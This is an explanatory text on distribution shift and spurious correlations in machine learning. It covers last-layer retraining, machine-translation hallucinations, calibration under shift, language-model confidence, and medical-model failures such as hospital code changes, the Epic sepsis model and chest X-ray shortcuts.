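| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

The averages weight each group by its share of the training data, so they show how much the repair lowers accuracy in the source domain. On Waterbirds, the average falls by almost four points because the background predicted the label well there. The gains are smaller on the two text tasks, and the worst group in MultiNLI remains more than seven points below the average.

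### What later work found in the features

The network's good features for birds may owe little to its training on Waterbirds. It had already been pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that includes many birds. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) took such a network, skipped the training on Waterbirds and fitted only the last layer on balanced images. Its worst-group accuracy was 88.2%, compared with 92.9% for a network that had trained on Waterbirds first. A larger network with more pretraining reached 94% without training on Waterbirds and 94.3% with it. Networks that started from random weights did poorly. Accuracy on Waterbirds is therefore a better measure of what pretraining supplies than of what a network learns from biased data, and Izmailov and colleagues advise against using it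 as the main measure of feature learning.

The same study supports the emphasis on weights in another way. Group DRO, a training method that concentrates on the group with the highest loss, had a worst-group accuracy of 90.6% on Waterbirds, compared with 68.8% for ordinary training in these runs. After both networks received a new last layer, they scored 90% and 91.1%. Group DRO had mostly improved the last layer, and its features were no better than those from ordinary training.

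An artificial test in the 2022 study by Kirichenko and colleagues shows when the right feature can be missing from a network. The top half of each image showed an easily recognised handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half showed something harder that determined the answer. When the two halves always agreed in training, the networks relied on the top half and got every image in the worst group wrong. Training a new last layer still recovered high accuracy if the bottom half showed a digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it showed a car or a truck. When the halves disagreed in as few as 1% of the training images, the new layer came close to the best possible accuracy even for cars and trucks.

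Some features respond to both the right cue and the surface one, so no choice of weights can separate the two. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) tested last-layer retraining on photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign lesions had a coloured patch beside them, and no malignant ones did. Retraining raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64.4% to 85.8%, but lowered it on benign lesions without a patch from 94.3% to 77.7%. Some of the units with large new weights responded to the lesion when there was no patch, and to the patch when there was one. The small balanced set, with only 240 images, may also have contributed to the drop on benign lesions.

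A network can also lose useful information before its last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, fitted the new classifier to selected features from every layer instead of only the last, and worst-group accuracy improved on several standard tests.

Earlier studies had reported gains even when the images for retraining were as unbalanced as the original ones, which would have made the method easy to apply. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, tested this by setting the group balance of each stage separately while holding the amount of data constant. Retraining brought significant gains only when its data were better balanced than the first-stage data. The results of retraining closely followed those of ordinary training on data with the same balance, with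 a correlation above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments.

Correcting the model therefore depends on examples in which the surface feature fails, and someone has to find them. If nobody knows what the surface feature is, one can instead give more weight to examples that the first model gets wrong or is unsure about. Automatic feature reweighting, a method that Hill and colleagues analysed, makes the weight proportional to e^(−γp), where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. With γ = 4, an example at p = 0.1 gets about 25 times as much weight as one at p = 0.9. Many of the examples that gain weight will be birds on the wrong background, but mislabelled images will gain weight too.

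### Does source accuracy predict target accuracy?

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found that, for many changes of domain, models that were more accurate in the source domain were generally more accurate in the target too. Every model lost accuracy in the target, but a plot of the models' target accuracy against their source accuracy lay close to a rising line. If surface features were a widespread problem, one might expect the best models in the source domain to be among the worst elsewhere, because they would have exploited those features most fully.

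The relation has exceptions. It held closely for Liu and colleagues' census models between younger and older Californians, but only weakly between California and Puerto Rico. Izmailov and colleagues compared average accuracy with worst-group accuracy for 78 networks on Waterbirds and another 78 on CelebA. On Waterbirds, many networks had worst-group accuracy near 20% even though their average accuracy differed. On CelebA, the network with the highest worst-group accuracy, 51%, had lower average accuracy than the largest network.

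Once every network had a new last layer, the points on both tasks lay close to a line. Networks with higher average accuracy generally had better features, but the ordinary last layer had hidden this by weighting those features badly. Source accuracy is therefore a reasonable guide for a developer choosing a model to adapt, but a poor guide to which model is safe to use unchanged.

A line drawn through averages can also hide groups of examples for which the relation reverses. Take two invented models and a target domain where a surface feature misleads in 20% of the examples:

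| | Source accuracy (%) | Target, feature harmless (%) | Target, feature misleading (%) | Target overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 85 | 60 | 80.0 |
| Model B | 95 | 93 | 50 | 84.4 |

Model B is better in the source domain and in the target domain overall, but ten points worse on the examples where the surface feature predicts the wrong answer.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard test sets for subsets in which models with higher source accuracy had lower target accuracy. Some of the subsets they found contained more than half of the target examples. Because a search through thousands of examples can turn up such a subset by chance, the reversal is evidence of a shared surface feature only if it also holds for models not used in the search. Even then, someone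 has to look at the examples to work out which feature misled the models with higher source accuracy.

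## What the failures look like in the output

When the parliamentary translation system had no entry for "voie(s)", it copied the French word into the English, so any reader could see the error. A neural system with the same gap in its training usually writes an English word instead.

In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles compared the two designs by training German-to-English systems on five kinds of text (laws, medical documents, software documentation, the Koran and film subtitles) and testing every system on all five. The table gives some of the BLEU scores.

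| Trained on | Tested on | Phrase-based | Neural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Medicine | 43.5 | 39.4 |
| Medicine | Law | 10.2 | 3.9 |
| Medicine | Software | 8.5 | 2.0 |
| Law | Medicine | 18.2 | 12.1 |
| Software | Medicine | 5.3 | 6.5 |
| Subtitles | Subtitles | 22.1 | 25.9 |
| Koran | Subtitles | 5.5 | 1.0 |

The phrase-based system scored higher in 17 of the 20 pairings of different domains. But both systems did badly, and the scores don't show how differently they failed. Below are their translations of "Schaue um dich herum", a subtitle that means "Look around you".

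| Trained on | Phrase-based | Neural |
|---|---|---|
| Law | In order to implement dich Schaue. | Sughum gravecorn. |
| Medicine | Schaue by dich around. | EMEA / MB / 049 / 01-EN-Final Work progamme for 2002 |
| Software | To Schaue by itself. | Switches to paused. |
| Koran | And you see. | Take heed of your own souls. |

Someone who knows no German can tell that "Schaue by dich around", from a phrase-based system, is a failed translation. The same reader couldn't tell that a neural system's "Take heed of your own souls" is wrong, although it has nothing to do with the German. This difference between the systems doesn't always hold, since a neural system also produced the obvious nonsense "Sughum gravecorn" and a phrase-based one produced the fluent but wrong "And you see".

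A phrase-based system has to account for every word of the input, even if it just copies the word, but a neural system that splits words into pieces does not have to copy. In a separate test on news, Koehn and Knowles looked at the unseen German verb "einkesselte", which means "closed in on". The phrase-based system copied the verb and wrote that police "einkesselte him", while the neural system split it into four pieces and wrote that police "stabbed him".

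Neural systems also have no rule against leaving words out. In the same test, the neural system dropped an estimated 5.9% of the German words, compared with 3.5% for the phrase-based system. Some of those omissions were probably harmless, but a reader who sees only the English cannot find the harmful ones.

### How a translation loses contact with its input

A neural translation system writes one token at a time. The probability of a whole translation y of the input x is

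p(y | x) = Πₜ p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

so every token depends on the input and on the tokens already written. A sentence about drug safety can come out of a line from the Koran as follows:

1. The first part of the network turns the German into vectors. If the German is unlike the training text, the vectors may carry little information about the right English words.
2. The second part chooses a first word. With little help from the input, it favours a common opening from the training domain, such as "Do".
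3. The next word depends on the German and on "Do". In drug leaflets "Do" is a strong clue to "not", while the German is still a weak clue to anything.
4. Each further word makes the rest of the stock sentence more probable, and the system finishes with "Do not drive or use machines."

Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, report an example of output from a system trained on medical text. The German source meant "So hearken not to those who deny", and the only part of that meaning left in the output was "not".

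Ordinary training encourages this reliance on earlier words. During training, the system predicts each word given the correct previous words from a human translation. In use, it predicts each word given its own previous words, which may be wrong. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias.

To see its effect, Wang and Sennrich took German sentences from new domains and measured the probability the system gave each word of the correct English translation and of a random English medical sentence of the same length. The correct translation's words got clearly higher probabilities only at the start. After the first few words, the probabilities were similar, so if the system started wrong, the rest of a wrong translation would score almost as well as the rest of the correct one.

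There is also evidence for the first step, in which the model gets weak information from the input. *Probing Causes of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translations* (2022) tested how well the input vectors identify the right translation of each word. Across five domains, accuracy was on average 15.2 points lower for inputs that led to invented translations than for all inputs. This is only a correlation, but we would expect it if the explanation were right.

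### How often it happens

Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019), in *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*, trained a phrase-based system and a neural one on medical text and tested them on the other four domains. Their average BLEU scores were almost identical, at 11.8 for the phrase-based system and 11.7 for the neural one. Müller then judged 100 translations per domain without knowing which system had produced them. He counted a translation as a hallucination, the usual term for invented output, if it was at least partly fluent but did not convey the content of the German. In the new domains, 35% of the neural translations were hallucinations, compared with 4% of the phrase-based ones. On medical text the figures were 2% and 1%. Müller had also mixed in human translations as a check, and 2% of those were counted as hallucinations, so the small percentages mean little.

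Unseen words explain only part of the problem. They made up 20% of the words in the software test and 18% in the subtitles, yet the neural system scored 17.1 on software and only 3.4 on subtitles. A neural system trained on all five domains scored 18.5 on the subtitles, so it was possible to translate them better.

Both groups changed the training to try to make the output depend more on the input. Müller and colleagues used reconstruction, which also trains the model to recover the German sentence from its own English translation. That is hard to do when the translation is a stock sentence about drug safety. Hallucinations fell from 35% to 29%, but the translations became somewhat less fluent.

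Wang and Sennrich used minimum risk training. After ordinary training, the system generates several complete translations of each sentence, and further training reduces the expected error

Σ p(ỹ | x) · Δ(ỹ, y)

where ỹ is a generated translation and Δ is its distance from the human translation y, measured with BLEU. The system therefore learns from sentences that contain its own mistakes. Two native speakers of German judged the results. The table gives the percentage of hallucinations in new domains for the stronger of two starting systems.

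| Training | Beam width 1 | Beam width 4 | Beam width 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27 | 33 | 39 |
| With minimum risk training | 24 | 26 | 32 |

A more thorough search made the translations worse, whereas a wider beam had raised the parliamentary system's BLEU scores. Invented probabilities show how this can happen. Suppose the first word of the correct translation has a probability of 0.3 and the first word of a stock sentence 0.1. Every later word has a probability of 0.4 in the correct translation and 0.5 in the stock sentence. After five more words, the probabilities are 0.3 · 0.4⁵ = 0.00307 for the correct translation and 0.1 · 0.5⁵ = 0.00313 for the stock sentence. A beam of width 1 would have dropped the stock sentence at the first word, but a wide beam keeps it long enough for it to become the more probable of the two.

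When minimum risk training removed a hallucination, the new translation was not always correct. For the sentence about those who deny, the new output was "Do not apply to dleugner", where "dleugner" is a damaged copy of the German "Ableugner" (denier). The judges rated it as less fluent than the hallucinated warning about machines. Wang and Sennrich still prefer it, and they are surely right for a reader who has to decide whether to trust the translation.

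These systems were small and trained on a single domain, so the percentages do not apply to current language models. The factorisation above still applies to models that generate text one token at a time, including speech recognisers that work this way, which can also produce made-up transcripts.

### Confidence under shift

If the words look normal, a user might hope to detect the problem from the model's confidence. A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to its chosen answer. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

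In the invented book-review classifier, a score s corresponds to a probability of praise of 1/(1 + e^(−s)). "A breeze to clean" scores 0, and the resulting probability of 50% shows that the model has no basis for choosing either label. "Predictable results every time" scores −1.5, so the model classifies it as a complaint with 82% confidence. An unseen word tends to lower a linear model's confidence because it adds nothing to the score, but a wrong weight affects the score as much as a correct one.

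The usual measure is expected calibration error. A researcher sorts the answers into groups by confidence, compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy, and averages the differences:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in group b and N the total. If 100 answers have 90% confidence and 80 of them are right, and another 100 have 60% confidence and 60 are right, the error is ½ · 0.1 + ½ · 0 = 0.05. A low error does not make the confidence useful. A model that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% has an error of zero, but its confidence cannot tell a user which answers to check.

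In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) measured calibration as the test data moved further from the training data. They distorted photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. As the distortion grew, accuracy fell, but confidence did not fall enough to match, and calibration error rose. The table summarises the calibration error over all 80 distorted versions of ImageNet.

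| Method | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Average of ten networks | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling divides all the scores by one number, T, before turning them into probabilities. A developer chooses T on held-out examples from the source domain. The method worked well in that domain and under slight distortion, but T stays the same however unfamiliar an input is. Ovadia and colleagues tested a model that predicts clicks on advertisements, simulating shift by replacing some feature values with random ones. Under that shift, temperature scaling raised the median error from 0.097 to 0.113.

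Averaging several separately trained networks did best on the photographs, presumably because their predictions are similar on familiar inputs and differ more on unfamiliar ones. It did not reduce the calibration error on the advertisements, where the median was 0.100. Networks trained on the same data can also learn the same wrong weight, and they would then give the same wrong answer.

### Language models on unfamiliar subjects

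A language model can also state its confidence in words. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, which reported 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. To vary difficulty without changing the subject, the researchers asked the models to guess a person's age at death, given their sex and an age they had already reached, and to state how likely the guess was to be within a certain number of years. For a margin of one year, the models reported 34.2% on average, while the true probability, based on life tables, was 9.6%. For a margin of 20 years, they were underconfident, reporting 80.5% when the true probability was 92.0%.

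Stated confidence therefore fell as questions got harder, but not by enough. A new domain usually makes questions harder for a model, so one would expect overconfidence there, although the experiment did not test a change of domain. The five reasoning models did much better on this task than the others, with a correlation of 0.94 between stated and true probability, compared with 0.48 for the rest.

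Rare diseases are closer to an unfamiliar subject. In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) asked eight small open models to diagnose patients from lists of their symptoms and to state their confidence. The first diagnosis was right in about 40% of cases for the less rare diseases and in at most 4.6% for the rarest. The drop is smaller, roughly two- to sixfold, if every disease counts equally instead of every patient. The models' stated confidence remained far too high on the rarest diseases.

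Even so, one model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUC of 0.90. But filtering by confidence is of limited use when few answers are right. A model with 4.6% accuracy correctly diagnoses 46 out of 1,000 patients with the rarest diseases, so if a doctor accepts its 100 most confident diagnoses, at most 46% of them can be right. Larger models were accurate enough to avoid this limit. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was right in 22.4% of cases when it reasoned before answering.

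A model can also decline to answer. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) asked models 6,000 expert questions on 42 topics and told them to answer only if confident. They defined the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get fully right. It was 81% for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting and 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model. But GPT-5 got 39% of all questions right and Haiku 16%, so GPT-5 gave about 49 wrong answers per 100 questions and Haiku 22. Haiku declined far more often, yet its definite answers were no more reliable than GPT-5's, with both models right a little over 40% of the time when they gave one. These models date from 2025 and rankings have changed since, but a low hallucination rate is still not proof that a model recognises its own gaps.

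Training can make a model's stated confidence better calibrated, and some of the gain carries over to other subjects. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models on mathematics problems to report their confidence before and after reasoning, and calibration also improved on science questions and trivia. The paper still describes calibration outside the training distribution as challenging. A correction can also do harm, as it did with the advertisements. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), one version of the method used the probabilities a model gives its tokens. When the researchers moved it from one set of mathematics problems to another, its confidence estimates were less well calibrated than the uncorrected probabilities.

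Conformal prediction returns a set of answers instead of a single confidence score, and makes the set large enough to contain the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%. This guarantee assumes that new questions resemble those used to calibrate the method. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that under domain shift the sets often fall short of that rate. Its remedy is to give more weight to calibration questions that are close to the new one, which can help only if the calibration data includes such questions.

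### Signs a user can observe

Confidence is thus a weak warning in a new domain. The output itself sometimes offers better clues, and they differ by cause.

| Sign | Cause it suggests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| copied or fragmented words | unseen word | "dleugner" |
| the same wrong term every time | new sense | "rapport" always translated as "report" |
| a frequent output chosen too often | wrong weight | "million" in place of "billion" |
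| an answer that stays the same when the decisive words change | surface feature, or an input with little influence | "France" in reply to a nonsense question about Paris |

A fragment such as "dleugner" is strong evidence of a word the system could not handle, because no fluent writer would produce it. A whole copied word is weaker evidence, because names and numbers often should be copied. In the news test by Koehn and Knowles, the phrase-based system translated 53.2% of unseen words correctly, and many of them were names and numbers. A system can also fail on a word without copying any of it, as in the "stabbed" example.

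Adaptation can remove a larger share of the visible errors than of the hidden ones. In *Impact of Domain-Adapted Multilingual Neural Machine Translation in the Medical Domain* (Rios, Chereji and colleagues, 2022), three translators marked wrong terms in 75 sentences translated from English to Romanian. After further training on medical text, the number of terms wrongly copied from the English fell by 59%, from 22 to 9, while all other errors with terms fell by 28%, from 76 to 55.

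The adapted system translated the "burst" periods of brain activity under anaesthesia as "arsură", a burn, in both sentences that mentioned them. A repeated wrong term like this fits a missing sense and a score error equally well. The more basic problem is that good translators also keep their terms consistent, so only someone who knows the right term will notice the error. Asking again helps little, as DeepSeek's answers about redefined contract terms showed.

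Spotting overuse of a frequent output requires many outputs and a rough idea of how often it should occur. More flu diagnoses in January, for example, are no cause for suspicion. Overuse also isn't always a sign of a wrong weight. The Wall Street Journal tagger probably produced too many proper nouns partly because of its default for unseen words. Sometimes a single output reveals a failure because it contains a stock phrase from the training domain that doesn't belong in the text. The medical system of Müller and colleagues changed a comparison with "Chinese production" to one with "a Chinese hamster ovary (CHO) cell".

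Changing the decisive words is the most informative check, because the user needs to know only that the change should matter. In the review "Christmas present, lid cracked", replacing "cracked" with "perfect" leaves the invented classifier's score at +0.8. It classifies both versions as praise, so it is right about the second only by luck. The unchanged score shows that the condition of the lid had no influence, but not whether "Christmas" or something else decided the answer. Deleting "Christmas" lowers the score to zero, which shows that this word decided it. With a language model, an unchanged answer could also come from a memorised fact, as with Paris and France. If the answer changes, the edited words had some influence, but it may still be too small in other sentences or point in the wrong direction.

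## The same failures in medicine, images, speech and automatic grading

In 2008 the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a hospital in Boston, replaced its intensive care records software, CareVue, with MetaVision. CareVue stored a patient's heart rate under the code 211, and MetaVision stored it under 220045. Nurses still measured heart rates the same way, but for a model trained on CareVue records with the codes as features, 211 disappeared from the data and 220045 replaced it, the equivalent of an unseen word.

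### Hospital codes as unseen words

Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019) measured the damage in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, using MIMIC-III, a public collection of this hospital's records. The public version hides the real dates by moving each patient's stay to some time between 2100 and 2200, so most researchers had trained and tested their models on all years mixed together. Nestor and colleagues obtained the real years and used 21,877 first stays in intensive care. The models had to predict from the first 24 hours of each stay whether the patient would die there. For each year from 2003 on, the team trained the models on all earlier years and tested them on that one.

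In the raw version, each of 181 measurements kept its own code. For another version, the researchers sorted the codes by hand into 68 clinical groups, converted the values to common units and averaged them. Codes 211 and 220045 went into one group, and three MetaVision codes for blood sugar went into another. The table gives the AUC (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) and its largest fall from the first test year to any later one.

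| Model | Average AUC, raw codes | Average AUC, groups | Largest fall, raw codes | Largest fall, groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (linear) | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM (neural network) | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D (neural network that models missing values) | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Grouping reduces the damage from the change of software, but it also raises the average by filling gaps, because a patient without one blood sugar test may have had another. The smaller drops are therefore better evidence than the higher average that the codes caused the failures, though the LSTM still lost 0.13 with grouped data.

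The new codes did more harm than an unseen word does in a review, because all the familiar codes vanished together, while a review that contains "breeze" keeps its other words. The models also received a marker for each code showing whether anyone had measured it that hour. After the switch, these markers made every patient look unexamined, and their weights presumably shifted the predictions.

With training on the newest records each year, only GRU-D began to recover, and that took about two years of MetaVision data. Compressing the raw codes to 68 numbers by principal component analysis, which keeps the combinations that vary most, gave worse results than using the codes unchanged. This is unsurprising because the new codes had never varied in the old records. Automatically matching the codes' written descriptions to a medical dictionary helped logistic regression and GRU-D somewhat, but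 not the other two models.

The usual test, which mixes all years together, would have hidden most of this. On raw codes, the random forest had an AUC of 0.82 in that test but averaged 0.76 on future years. On grouped codes, it had 0.86 in that test and averaged 0.85 on future years.

### A sepsis model in other hospitals

Moving a model to another hospital usually changes much more than the codes. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients do better if treatment starts early. More than half of American hospitals use record software from Epic Systems, which also sells a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis. The original version was a linear scorer. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate: researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*, Epic built it from more than 400,000 patient encounters in three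 health systems between 2013 and 2015.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. They measured an AUC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays and still missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. In a statement reported in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic said that a higher alert threshold would be appropriate for attending physicians and nurses. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but cannot change the AUC, which depends only on the order of the scores.

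Part of the gap came from how each side measured success. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use differently. Epic had also dated each case from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. His team used a definition closer to that of the federal health agencies and left out scores that came after a clinician had intervened. So the hospital, the years, the definition and the timing all differed from Epic's own test. The 2021 study measured the total loss but could not show how much each difference contributed.

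Later studies came closer by holding some of them fixed. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, used the same Michigan hospital, model and definition of sepsis, and changed only which predictions they counted. The AUC was 0.87 when they counted every prediction up to discharge, and 0.62 when they counted only those made before the patient met the definition. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when they also removed predictions made after the first sign of treatment, such as an order for antibiotics or a blood culture.

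Blood culture orders are associated with sepsis because doctors place them when they already suspect an infection. The order is a surface feature, but unlike the background of a bird photograph, it will keep predicting sepsis wherever doctors treat suspected cases, so testing the model at a second hospital may not reveal the model's reliance on it. A warning based on the order is of little use to the doctor who placed it. Some of the fall to 0.47 must have another cause, since earlier predictions are based on fewer test results.

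To test the effect of the definition, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, applied the second version of Epic's model to 198,494 patient encounters at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in Massachusetts. They scored the same predictions against three official definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.85 with the definition that health agencies use for surveillance, 0.89 with the one on which the model was trained, and 0.94 with the one that American hospitals use for quality reports. The AUC therefore differed by up to 0.09 with no change in the model or the patients. The definitions also date the start of sepsis differently, so this difference includes some of the effect of timing.

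Performance also depends on the hospital. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions at four health systems, using the same definition throughout. The original version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Since the model and the definition were the same everywhere, this range must come from differences in the patients and in how the hospitals work. The table shows the second version, which every site first fine-tuned on its own past patients.

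| Health system | Encounters with sepsis (%) | AUC | Score at which alerts catch 60% of cases | Alerts that were right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1 | 0.82 | 14 | 13 |
| Oregon Health & Science | 6.4 | 0.85 | 29 | 26 |
| Emory | 3.5 | 0.90 | 37 | 25 |
| MetroHealth | 1.8 | 0.92 | 35 | 20 |

Even after fine-tuning, the same score means different things at different hospitals. If Michigan adopted Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its cases. The new version performed much better than the old one before doctors had recognised the sepsis, with AUCs of 0.80 to 0.90. But Epic introduced local fine-tuning at the same time as it replaced the linear model with one built from decision trees, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from fine-tuning.

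Michigan and Oregon have the lower AUCs and more sepsis. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes an earlier comparison of nine hospitals, where the original version also did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. Label shift alone cannot explain this pattern. The AUC compares a random patient who has sepsis with a random patient who doesn't, so it stays the same if only the proportion of the two changes. The patients themselves must differ, and the researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in people who are already very ill.

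The signs that help identify sepsis can differ between departments of the same hospital. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* reports that 95.1% of the clinical variables in its study had a statistically significant association with sepsis in the emergency department, but only 37.7% did in intensive care. White blood cell count, a routine sign of infection, did not distinguish patients with sepsis from others in some departments. Lactate was the only variable associated with sepsis in all nine. The percentages partly reflect the number of patients, because an association must be stronger to reach significance in a department with fewer patients. Still, scores with fixed rules were less accurate where their variables were more weakly associated with sepsis, as one would expect if the right weights differ between departments.

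### X-rays that reveal the hospital

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American institutions. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana University's network. The researchers trained neural networks on Mount Sinai images, on NIH images and on both together, and tested them on separate patients.

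| Trained on | AUC at Mount Sinai | AUC at NIH | AUC on both combined | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on the combined test, yet only 0.805 and 0.733 within each hospital. In the combined test it could gain by giving every Mount Sinai image a higher score. Suppose a model looks at nothing except the hospital. If a share a of the pneumonia images and a share b of the other images come from Mount Sinai, and equal scores count as half right, its AUC is

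(1 + a − b) / 2

Zech and colleagues tested a model that scored chest X-rays for pneumonia using only the hospital they came from, and measured an AUC of 0.861 on pooled data from Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health. The AUC of such a model is (1 + a − b)/2, where a is the fraction of X-rays with pneumonia that came from Mount Sinai and b is the same fraction for X-rays without pneumonia. The published results imply that a was about 0.92 and b about 0.20, which gives 0.86.

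A network can easily identify the hospital an X-ray came from. One trained for this purpose correctly identified the source of 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. An obvious clue was the metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right. Covering the token would have done little to hide the source, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

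To show that the pneumonia networks exploited this, the researchers built five collections of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In each collection, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and only the way those cases were split between the hospitals changed.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai (%) | Pneumonia at NIH (%) | AUC on both hospitals | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
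| 9 | 1 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital an image came from predicted pneumonia, the higher the model scored on those two hospitals, but none of that gain carried over to Indiana. This is strong evidence that the model relied on the surface feature, because nothing else about the collections was deliberately changed. It is weaker evidence that accuracy at Indiana fell, because Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia and the uncertainty ranges of its five scores overlap.

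The model whose score drops most outside its home hospitals can still be the best one there. In the earlier table, the network trained on both hospitals lost the most on moving to Indiana, from 0.931 to 0.815, but still had the highest score there. The surface feature also cannot explain every loss. A network trained only on NIH images cannot gain from recognising the NIH, since all its training images come from there, yet its AUC fell to 0.695 at Mount Sinai. Mount Sinai's patients were sicker, and its labels counted pneumonia even when the radiologist had only mentioned it as possible. The study could not separate these two causes.

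Training on data from a single hospital does not remove the problem either. Within Mount Sinai, a network distinguished X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one make stored its images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so the make of scanner was another clue to the diagnosis.

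Some markings in medical images come from treatment. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, which is easier to see on an X-ray than the collapse itself. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports that classifiers did worse on two public collections when tested without the images that showed drains. Like the blood culture orders, a drain is linked to the diagnosis in any hospital, but it is inserted only after someone has made that diagnosis, so the patients who need the model don't have one.

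COVID-19 gave researchers a reason to build X-ray classifiers quickly. If most images of infected patients come from one source and most images of healthy people from another, a classifier can predict the label from the source alone. *Impact of lung segmentation on the diagnosis and explanation of COVID-19* (2020) describes an investigation that found many high-scoring systems relied on shortcuts. The paper also tests whether isolating the lungs before classification helps. Cropping removes tokens and written labels at the edge of the image, but it probably leaves many other clues to the source, since the hospital could be identified from most regions of Zech and colleagues' X-rays.

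Images from a single institution can also differ over time. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024), a COVID-19 classifier had an AUC of 0.76 on one set of patients and 0.67 on a second set from the same institution that extended almost a year later. Patients, treatments and the virus all changed during the pandemic, and the two AUCs cannot show which of these changes mattered.

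### Animals at new camera sites

Biologists count wild animals with camera traps, which photograph whatever passes. Each camera stays in one place, so its images all have nearly the same background. If one camera mostly photographs coyotes, a model trained on its images learns to treat the bushes in the background as evidence for "coyote", much as models learned to treat water as evidence for waterbirds in the Waterbirds images. Relying on the bushes raises the model's score when it is tested on other pictures from the same camera.

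*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) used twenty cameras to measure the effect. It trained systems on images from some locations and tested them at others, where the background and lighting were new. The systems did poorly at the new locations, and their performance dropped more on naming the species than on finding the animal in the picture. That difference makes sense if the systems can still detect an animal but rely on its surroundings to identify it.

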